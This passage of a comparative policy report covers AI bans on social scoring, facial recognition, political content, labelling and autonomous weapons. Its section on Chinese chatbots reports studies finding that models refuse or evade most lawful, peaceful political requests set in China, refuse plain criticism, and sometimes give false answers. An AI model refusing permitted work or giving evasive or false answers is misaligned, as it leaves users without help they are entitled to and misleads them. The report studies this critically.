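The government issued the final resolution on 9 July 2026 without the ranking, according to The Vietnamese's *Việt Nam Drops 'Citizen Ranking' in New 2026 Digital Citizen Resolution* (2026). The resolution kept the rewards. Vietnam Law Magazine's *Vietnam designates October 15 as National Digital Citizen Day* reports that people who put five kinds of personal information into the app and complete eligible procedures online can get half off the car registration fee without having to collect points.

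### How the bans compare

| Question | EU | Texas | Kazakhstan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What act is forbidden? | Scoring that leads to unrelated or disproportionate treatment | Nearly the same, plus scoring that may violate legal rights | Scoring itself | None in its AI rules |
| Who must obey? | Companies and public bodies | State and local government | Anyone who creates or operates the system | Nobody |
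| Is it legally binding? | Yes | Yes | Yes | UNESCO's text is not |
| What is exempt? | National security; lawful scoring for a specific purpose | Companies, hospital districts, public universities | Whatever a law allows | Not applicable |
| Who enforces it? | National regulators, with no action announced by early 2026 | Attorney general only | The state, with fines for harm | Nobody |

The EU and Texas agree most closely on social scoring. In both, a city would break the law if it used AI to rate how trustworthy its residents were and cut the benefits of those who volunteered too little. The two differ on scoring by private companies. Kazakhstan also forbids the city's system, though its parliament can decide otherwise. China has agreed with all of them through UNESCO, but without accepting any legal duty.

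### Can a ban restrain a state without independent courts?

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that European wording has the same effect elsewhere. A ban on scoring by the state works only if someone can enforce it against the state. The Dutch government lost in court over SyRI and gave up the system. In Kazakhstan, the president has a large say in choosing judges and faces little opposition in parliament, so a citizen who sued a ministry over an illegal score would probably lose. On this view, Kazakhstan's ban serves mostly to reassure foreign investors.

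The usual reply is that such laws still bind companies. A Kazakh judge who would not rule against the president may well rule against a bank or a landlord, and private scoring can also do a lot of harm. The Kazakh law also gives some companies a practical reason to comply. Owners of high-risk systems can apply to join an official list of trusted systems, but they must first pass an audit that checks for prohibited functions.

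A central government can restrain its local officials even without independent courts. China's central government did this in 2020 when it limited what cities could punish, because it wanted uniform rules and local schemes had embarrassed it. But it can change those limits whenever it likes, and nobody in China can enforce them against it.

Vietnam's citizens had neither a ban on scoring nor independent courts, but the government still dropped the ranking after they complained. It may have had other reasons, and it has not ruled out trying again. Kazakhstan's exception at least requires a law, so a ministry that wanted to score citizens with AI should have to propose it openly, which would give people a chance to object.

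## Facial recognition and police surveillance

When Kazakhstan and Vietnam borrowed from the EU's list of prohibited AI uses, both left out live facial recognition by police. Police use the technology to find murder suspects and missing children, and some forces also use it to identify protesters, so few governments want to do without it. The EU, China and the United States all restrict what companies may do with people's faces, but they differ widely in how they restrict the police.

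### Four EU bans on predicting and sorting people

Besides live facial recognition, Article 5 of the AI Act bans four practices that matter for surveillance. These four bans apply to companies as well as public bodies.

Nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. In one of the European Commission's examples, a police force tries to predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. There is an exception for AI that supports a human's assessment in cases with verifiable facts, according to WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024). Software that predicts where burglaries will happen is usually legal too, because it assesses places rather than people.

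The ban on scraping covers AI systems that build or expand a facial recognition database by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security camera footage. The American company Clearview AI built its business this way. The ban does not stop the police from collecting pictures of a particular suspect. It also does not cover scraping faces to train an image generator, since that does not build a recognition database.

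The Act also bans AI that uses biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to infer someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban exempts some sorting of biometric data by the police. The preamble gives the harmless example of sorting pictures by hair or eye colour, but the exemption is worded more broadly.

The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. A call centre may not use AI to track whether its staff sound angry, but this ban does not stop it from tracking whether its customers do. Police and border officers may use emotion recognition on suspects and travellers, although the Act treats such systems as high-risk.

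### How European police can get permission to scan a crowd

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. In June 2023 the European Parliament supported a complete ban on using it in public spaces. That December, Parliament agreed with the member states to allow exceptions, as Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU* reports. Under the final text, police who want to use the technology in a public space must go through five steps.

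1. Its country must pass a law that allows the practice. Without one, the police may not use live recognition at all. The law can permit fewer purposes than the AI Act does, but not more.
2. The police must have a permitted purpose. They can search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They can try to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life or safety. They can also look for suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime, including murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.
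3. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, they can register it later in urgent cases.
4. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.
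5. They must report each use to the national regulators, and may not take a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of a match alone.

The Commission's guidelines also bar police from using facial recognition to search for a shoplifter or to scan a crowd without a specific target, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

Part of Article 5 does not bind police forces in Ireland and Denmark. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the bans on police uses rest on the EU's data protection powers, while the other bans rest on its powers over the single market. Ireland and Denmark have treaty opt-outs that cover some EU policing rules made under the data protection powers.

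### Do the exceptions swallow the rule?

CDT Europe, a digital rights group critical of the exceptions, warned while the Act was being negotiated that police use of facial recognition would "become the rule and not the exception", according to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*. Police who may search for a kidnapper anywhere in a city need suitable cameras throughout it, and once these are in place, a later government can widen the list of permitted purposes. The list is already fairly long and includes participation in a criminal organisation that commits any of the other listed crimes.

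The critics' best argument is that the Act treats live identification differently from identification after the event, as Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification: Much ado about nothing?* (2024) stresses. Police can film a demonstration and run the recording through facial recognition the next day without breaking the Article 5 ban. For someone afraid to attend a protest, it makes little difference whether the police identify them on the day or a week later. Police will need approval to search recordings for a known suspect, and will not be allowed to search without a target, only from December 2027, because the 2026 amendment postponed these and other high-risk rules until then.

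In March 2025, weeks after the ban took effect, Hungary's parliament made it possible to prohibit Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attending a prohibited march was only a minor offence. Rights groups argued that this use of facial recognition broke Article 5. The government could answer that the identification is not live, because Hungarian police send still images to a forensic institute for matching. Large crowds marched in Budapest that June, and the police later announced that they would not fine participants. The case therefore never produced a ruling on how long the delay must be before facial recognition no longer counts as live and is permitted.

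Defenders reply that the Act's preamble (reproduced by SpringLex) describes the exceptions as "exhaustively listed and narrowly defined", and that the police must justify each use to someone outside the force. Britain, by contrast, had no statute specifically about live facial recognition in 2024. British police scanned nearly 4.7 million faces with live cameras that year, often from vans parked in shopping streets, the Guardian and Liberty Investigates found. An EU force would struggle to get permission for many of those operations.

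The EU ban should prevent routine live scanning of the street, as its defenders say, if judges take the test for exceptions seriously. But critics are right that the ban does not cover recordings, and most police work with facial recognition uses recordings or photographs. How the ban works in practice will become clearer once the Commission has published several years of figures on live use, as the Act requires.

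### Borders, shops and exports

The ban on live recognition covers "publicly accessible spaces", which the preamble says do not include border control areas. Since October 2025, the EU has used its Entry/Exit System to record the faces and fingerprints of most non-EU short-stay visitors at its borders. The Act also exempts systems used only for military or intelligence purposes. According to *Recital 33*, the police do not need prior approval to identify someone who refuses or is unable to give a name during an identity check.

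Shops and stadiums also fall outside the rule on live recognition, which covers only law enforcement. Other users do not need the special authorisation (*Recital 38*), but they still have to follow data protection law, which is often stricter for them than the AI Act is for the police. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for using facial recognition to spot people whom courts had barred from its stores.

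European companies can still export much of what the Act bans at home. WilmerHale points out that the Act forbids police from using live facial recognition but does not forbid its sale. The other bans cover sales, but only on the EU market. The Act therefore does not appear to stop a European company from selling software that infers religion from faces to a foreign police force, if nobody uses the software or its results in the EU.

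Amnesty International reported in 2020 that a French company had supplied facial recognition to the police in Shanghai and that a Dutch company had sold emotion recognition software to Chinese public security bodies. A separate EU regulation from 2021 requires a licence to export some surveillance technology if the authorities tell the exporter that it may be used for repression. The EU therefore restricts such exports case by case rather than prohibiting them.

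China and the United States have no general ban on such exports either. The political scientist Steven Feldstein counted 63 countries with AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies in 2019, and 32 with technology from American ones. The US government has restricted what American companies can sell to particular buyers. In October 2019 it put SenseTime, Hikvision and other Chinese companies on a trade blacklist over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

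### China restrains companies first

China's main rules on facial recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. The internet regulator wrote them with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. China Development Brief's *Security Management Measures Concerning the Application of Facial Recognition Technology* describes them as China's first dedicated legal framework for the "social use" of the technology.

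The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) require anyone who uses facial recognition to have a specific purpose and show that the technology is necessary for it. They must tell people what they collect and why, and assess the risks in advance. If they rely on consent, they must obtain it separately, let people withdraw it, and get it from a parent for a child under 14. They may not make a face scan the only way to prove identity if another method would work. Once an organisation stores the faces of 100,000 people, it has 30 working days to register with the provincial internet regulator.

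These rules address a public complaint about companies. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer in Hangzhou, sued a safari park that had started to require face scans from season-ticket holders, and the courts ordered the park to delete his data. Under the 2025 measures, a customer in his position could insist on another way to enter. The measures do not apply to research or to training algorithms, an exemption that their English translators at Georgetown University call a loophole.

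The measures do not explicitly exempt the police, but several articles do not apply where another law or regulation provides otherwise, for example on notifying people or on how long to keep their data. The consent rules apply only where consent is the legal basis for using the data, and China's data protection law lets state bodies process personal data without consent when their official duties require it. Facial recognition cameras in public places must be "necessary to maintain public security", a test that the police can meet far more easily than a shopping centre can.

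A separate regulation, in force since April 2025, governs the camera networks that government departments build in public places such as main roads and stations. It bans cameras in hotel rooms, dormitories and changing rooms, and requires operators to keep recordings for at least 30 days. It does not require a judge to approve a search for someone's face.

China drafted a version of Europe's ban on sorting people by sensitive traits but did not adopt it. The 2023 draft of its facial recognition measures would have forbidden organisations to use the technology to analyse people's race, ethnicity, religion, health or social class without their consent, except for national security or public safety. The final measures also raised the registration threshold from 10,000 faces to 100,000. According to Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology*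 (2025), some of the changes were meant to avoid excessive restraints on the technology.

The measures also encourage companies to verify people through the state's population database and its online identity service, so that they store less facial data themselves. This probably reduces leaks, but protecting people from companies this way can also give the government more information about them.

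### What is known about police use in China

China accepted UNESCO's statement against mass surveillance, but its police use facial recognition on a larger scale than any European force has. The best public evidence comes from the government's own bidding documents. The New York Times analysed more than 100,000 of them in 2022 and found that police planned to put cameras where people eat, shop and travel, and sometimes inside private businesses such as karaoke bars. In one document, police in Fujian province estimated that they stored 2.5 billion facial images at any given time.

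Police have also used the technology to identify members of an ethnic group. The same newspaper reported in 2019 that a system in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had screened residents 500,000 times in one month to check whether they were Uyghurs. A European police force would find this practice very hard to defend under the ban on inferring race.

These figures are several years old, and bidding documents show what the police wanted to buy but not how well it worked. Estimates put the number of cameras in China in the hundreds of millions, but that total includes ordinary cameras without facial recognition.

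### American limits are local

No federal statute bans facial recognition in the United States, so the limits vary by state and city. In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using the technology. Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020 and also banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public. Vermont forbids nearly all police use, and Washington state generally requires a warrant for live identification. Virginia effectively banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021 but allowed it again a year later.

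An American city's ban on facial recognition can be stricter than the EU's. San Francisco's, unlike the EU's, doesn't let a judge approve a search for a kidnapper. But it binds only the city government, and federal agents can work there under their own rules. Since 2025, immigration officers have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces in the street, and according to a government document, people cannot decline to be scanned.

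Local limits are also difficult to enforce. The Washington Post revealed in 2025 that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras for about two years, although a city ordinance allowed facial recognition only for particular suspects in serious cases. Lawsuits have sometimes worked better. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of a false match, he sued, and the city agreed in 2024 that officers would not arrest anyone based on facial recognition alone, much as the EU rule requires.

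### Who may buy Clearview's faces

Clearview AI has collected tens of billions of pictures from the internet and sells searches of them, mainly to the police. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. All four relied on data protection law because the AI Act's ban did not yet apply. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, rejects the regulators' authority over it, and there is no sign that it has paid.

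The American cases ended differently. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data. In the 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database. It also agreed not to serve police in Illinois for five years, but it can still sell to police elsewhere and to federal agencies. In a separate class action, a judge in 2025 approved a settlement that gives the people in the pictures a 23% stake in the company. The stake was worth about $52 million at the time, and they may profit if police buy more searches.

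Europe and the United States both object to Clearview selling its service to shops and private individuals. Europe also objects to the database itself, no matter who searches it. The American settlements mostly let Clearview keep the database but limit who can buy access.

### The American list of uses banned for security agencies

For about nineteen months, the United States had something the EU's AI Act lacks, a published list of AI uses forbidden to its own military and intelligence agencies. President Biden's administration issued it in October 2024 to accompany a national security memorandum on AI. The Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to:

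- profile or track people solely because they exercised rights such as free speech or assembly
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, sex, religion or similar traits
- infer emotions from data about a person, without a lawful and justified reason
- infer religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone
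- make the final decision on someone's immigration status

The remaining bans concerned intelligence reports, estimates of civilian casualties and nuclear weapons. Several of the surveillance bans resemble Article 5 but had broad exceptions. For example, the ban on tracking people "solely" for protected activity did not cover an agency that tracked a protester both for protesting and for a suspected crime. The framework classed live biometric tracking as "high-impact" rather than banning it, so agencies had to test the system and assess its risks first.

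The list almost certainly no longer applies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the framework was the guidance Biden's memorandum ordered. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls Biden's memorandum outdated and says it burdened the government with "ideological mandates".

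The new memorandum forbids security agencies from using AI for censorship or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, because such surveillance was already illegal. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, objects that the memorandum contains no list of banned uses and no minimum safeguards. EPIC also points out that the memorandum refers to the privacy of American "citizens", although the law protects many non-citizens too. The memorandum ordered officials to write a replacement policy within 90 days, by early September, but they do not appear to have published one.

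### Anthropic refuses to allow mass surveillance

A dispute over government contracts tested whether a company could set limits that the law does not. Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, had supplied the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, since 2025. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

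The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether existing law was enough to prevent mass surveillance of Americans, though neither seemed to want such surveillance. A Pentagon spokesman said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in it and called it illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic told the department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, American agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An analyst can use such data to study a few people, but an AI system could combine it into profiles of millions.

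On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He threatened either to force the company to provide Claude under a law for essential industries or to declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

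The courts have disagreed about the punishment. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and she blocked the government-wide ban. She noted that the department could choose any supplier it liked but could not impose such sweeping penalties. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law. It found the designation reasonable by two votes to one, accepting Hegseth's concern that a restricted model might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

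On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

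The government's supporters have a reasonable point about who should decide, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the August ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. However, Congress has not decided how far the military may use AI to watch Americans, so without the company's terms there would have been no specific limit on that surveillance.

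Those terms were a weak limit in any case, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means to enforce them. It might never have learned of a violation. Hegseth also told the company that other suppliers had not raised such concerns. Trump's June memorandum now orders security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent them from using an AI system they depend on. It also tells them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy.

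### Agreement stops at the police station

All three systems give people some protection from companies that collect their facial data, although in America much of it comes from state law. Their rules on government use of facial recognition have much less in common.

| Practice | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop scans customers' faces | Usually needs explicit consent | Needs notice, a necessary purpose and usually consent | No general federal rule; Illinois requires consent |
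| A company scrapes faces for a recognition database | Banned | Usually unlawful without consent | No federal ban; Illinois requires consent |
| An employer reads workers' emotions | Banned except for medical or safety reasons | No specific ban; data law applies | No federal ban |
| Police scan faces live in the street | Banned, with exceptions that need a national law and approval for each use | Allowed for public security | No federal ban; some cities and states forbid or limit it |
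| Intelligence agencies use facial recognition | Outside the AI Act | Governed by other laws | No published list of banned AI uses since June 2026 |

Only the EU has put limits on the police in a general AI law. One reason is that the European Parliament could refuse to pass the law without them, even though national governments wanted more freedom for their police. In China, the ministry in charge of the police helped write the facial recognition rules and helps enforce them. In the United States, Congress has left the question to cities, states and judges, and the president could withdraw the rules for security agencies without Congress.

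Even without an AI ban, the Constitution limits American police. It forbids unreasonable searches, and in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's phone location history. The court has not decided whether the same reasoning applies to a network of cameras that can track a face across a city.

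## Political content and ideology

China's broadest AI prohibitions concern what a model may produce about politics. The EU and the United States have no equivalent, and American courts would almost certainly strike one down. But China, the EU and some American states all require labels on AI-generated media, and their laws on labelling are much more alike.

### What China forbids

Article 4 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires those who provide or use such services to uphold the "core socialist values". These are twelve official ideals, including patriotism and harmony but also democracy and freedom, as the Communist Party understands them. The article also forbids content that:

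- incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system
- endangers national security or harms the nation's image
- incites separatism or undermines national unity and social stability
- promotes terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred
- is violent, obscene, or both false and harmful

Most governments forbid some of this content, such as incitement to terrorism. The clauses on image, unity and stability go much further, because accurate criticism can violate them. A true account of how officials covered up an epidemic could harm the nation's image, a term the measures do not define.

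Companies are responsible, as producers, for whatever their models generate, even when a user asked for it. If they find illegal content, they must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. They must also report users who break the law and act against them, for example by suspending them. The internet regulator, the CAC, can have foreign services blocked if they do not comply.

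Because the measures cover only services for the public, a state laboratory can run an unfiltered model for its own staff.

### The exam a chatbot has to pass

The State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), translates Article 4 into numerical requirements. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft it. The standard is officially a recommendation, but regulators use it when they register AI services, so companies can hardly ignore it.

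The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group contains the political and public-order bans from Article 4. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. An assessor tests the model in three ways:

1. The assessor asks at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more that covers all 31 risks. At least 90% of the answers must be free of every risk.
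2. The assessor asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, from a bank of 500 or more. It must refuse at least 95% of them.
3. The assessor asks at least 300 questions that the model should answer, from another bank of 500 or more. It may refuse no more than 5%.

Because of the third test, a model cannot pass by refusing all political questions. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". But a company that writes its own question bank can keep these questions easy.

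The standard also requires companies to sample each source of training data and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Registration and enforcement

Any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. China had 302 registered services at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

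The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) counts 1,245 registered generative AI services by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications that run on registered models had registered with local offices. ABC Color's *China ya registra 1.245 servicios de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026) reports that Chinese generative AI services have more than 700 million users.

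The CAC also checks services after launch. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* quotes its report on a 2025 campaign in which companies improved their filters for "politically sensitive and pornographic content". In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, regulators acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million illegal items, according to the July newsletter of the law firm Merits & Tree. These totals do not show how many cases concerned politics. Even so, no ban in the EU's AI Act has a comparable enforcement record.

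### What Chinese models refuse

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how political restrictions affect the models themselves. The researchers gave four Chinese and four American models 216 requests, in English, for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set identical requests in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, changing only the names of the cities and the government.

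| Setting of the request | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0% |
| Fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the location to China, Kimi refused and pointed the user to official channels.

American models also refused more often when the setting was China, perhaps because organising a petition there is riskier for the user. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, similarly reports in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that the models it tested were more likely to advise against protests if the government was repressive.

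Chinese models were most reluctant to help people organise. They refused 60% of requests to mobilise others and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media also found that censors were more concerned about collective action than criticism. But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, which suggests that companies block more than they need to.

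When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models more often evaded a request than refused it. Evasive answers made up 23% of the total, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would therefore miss much of the censorship.

Pan and Xu tested models from 2023 and early 2025 with 145 questions about Chinese politics. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time and DeepSeek 36%, while no model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

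Censorship can also make a model look safer than it is. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures whether models will help spread political claims, and Chinese models complied less than most Western ones. The researchers then tested 50 factual claims critical of China, including that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. They concluded that censorship partly explained the low compliance of models from two Chinese companies.

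None of this proves that the regulations caused the refusals, since Chinese models may have learned from text that had already been censored. However, Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found several American models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, so their training data included some of that material too.

Pan and Xu also found that the gap between Chinese and foreign models was smaller on less sensitive questions, so general differences in quality are unlikely to explain it. The CAC itself reported that companies strengthened their political filters during its campaign, which is more direct evidence that regulation matters.

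### The American order on "woke AI"

The US government has also objected to the politics of AI models, but its rule covers only the models it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only large language models whose developers follow two principles.

The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order defines DEI to include distorting facts about race or sex and incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

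Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. An openly conservative or progressive chatbot could therefore comply. Bias that a model picks up by accident does not break this rule, though it may still make the answers untruthful.

The order told the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing policy, to write guidance that gives vendors leeway. Vendors can comply with the order's second principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The guidance could also make exceptions for national security systems.

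The office's December 2025 guidance relies mainly on documentation and a way for users to report problems. If a vendor breaks the contract and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

Chinese and American officials both demand truthful AI, but they would judge the same answer differently. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen killings may pass the Chinese test but violate the American principle of truth-seeking. An American vendor can comply by disclosing its political instructions, but a Chinese company cannot.

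### Can a purchasing rule change private models?

Defenders of the order say that any customer may decide what to buy. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), pointed out that the order does not tell companies to produce or avoid particular outputs. The order itself says that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace.

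Critics expect it to influence private models anyway. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, urged AI companies to fight it. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls its implications for Black communities deeply concerning. A company that fears losing a contract might train its model to avoid well-documented facts about discrimination, and it would probably sell the same model to everyone else.

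OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly want the government's business, since each offered its chatbot to federal agencies for a dollar or less in August 2025. But a company can give government customers a different system prompt without retraining the model, so the order won't necessarily change the public version.

The First Amendment also limits what the government can do. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the programme it funds. If an agency cancelled a company's contract because of the politics of the company's public chatbot, the company could rely on that ruling, though the case concerned grants rather than purchases.

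The FTC may have more influence over private models. In December 2025 Trump told the agency to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI, and when that ban overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The FTC published a draft policy statement on the manipulation of AI outputs in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree. If the FTC starts treating political slant as deception, American policy will extend beyond government purchases.

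### Europe leaves political speech to other laws

The AI Act does not ban any political opinion or require models to be neutral. It classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but does not forbid them. General speech laws also apply to chatbot output. Those laws are stricter than American ones, and some vary by country. Holocaust denial is a crime in France and Germany, for example. In November 2025 Paris prosecutors began investigating Grok posts that cast doubt on the gas chambers at Auschwitz.

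Europe has also restricted political media more directly. In March 2022 the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting, and its General Court upheld the ban on RT France that July. The ban differs from Chinese censorship because RT could challenge it in an independent court and Europeans may still repeat Russia's arguments themselves. China could still cite it as evidence that Europeans censor propaganda too.

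### Labels on AI-generated media

Under China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, AI companies must add a visible or audible label to material that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's data that identifies the service. University of Turku researcher Xiaotong Sun calls this dual labelling. Platforms must look for hidden labels and warn viewers, and users must declare AI-generated material when they post it. The rules also ban maliciously removing labels. In February 2026 regulators took action against false information that lacked labels, according to Merits & Tree.

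Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires AI companies to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. The 2026 amendment gave companies until 2 December to do this for systems already on the market. People who publish deepfakes in their work must disclose that the material is artificial. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

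The United States has no general federal requirement to label AI-generated content. California requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, and legislators chose the same starting date as the EU, 2 August 2026.

| Question | China | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must AI companies add hidden marks? | Yes | Yes | Under some state laws, such as California's |
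| Who must tell the audience? | AI companies, platforms and people who post | People who publish deepfakes in their work | Political advertisers in some states |
| Is satire exempt? | No | No, but the label can be discreet | Courts have struck down some labelling duties for satire |

### American courts reject election deepfake laws

More than half the American states have passed laws on political deepfakes. Some ban deceptive fakes close to an election, while others only require a label.

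A 2024 California law banned materially deceptive election content for 120 days before a vote, and in some cases for 60 days after it. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label. A second law required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, sued. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the first law for violating free speech and the second for conflicting with a federal law that protects platforms.

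Even the labelling requirement for satire had failed in an earlier ruling in the case. The label had to be as large as any other text in the video, and the judge noted that it would fill the whole screen in Kohls's video. In January 2026 another federal judge struck down Hawaii's law after a challenge by the Babylon Bee, a satirical website.

The judges did not doubt that deepfakes could deceive voters, but American law leaves most political lies for voters and rival candidates to answer. Narrower rules are more likely to survive in court. California also requires political committees to disclose the use of AI in their advertisements, and Kohls's lawsuit left that law in place.

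### Why labelling is easier to share

A label shows people how a video was made but doesn't stop them from watching it, so governments can require labels without agreeing on which opinions are dangerous. Governments also give up very little by requiring labels, as they do by banning sexual deepfakes, and companies can use much of the same labelling technology in products for several markets.

The EU mainly wants labels so that people know when they are looking at a fake. China wants that too, but hidden labels also help officials trace material to the service that produced it, and Chinese services must verify their users' identities.

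A German comedian who makes an AI video of the chancellor singing can publish it with a discreet label. In China, a similar video of Xi Jinping would be illegal even with a label, and the label could help the police find out who made it.

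## Autonomous weapons

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's convention applies to weapons, because both exclude national defence. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. These talks have lasted longer than any other attempt to agree on an AI prohibition, but they have not yet produced one. Both the supporters and the opponents of a prohibition include democracies and dictatorships.

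### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most governments that want a treaty favour banning autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully or that operate without human control, and regulating the rest.

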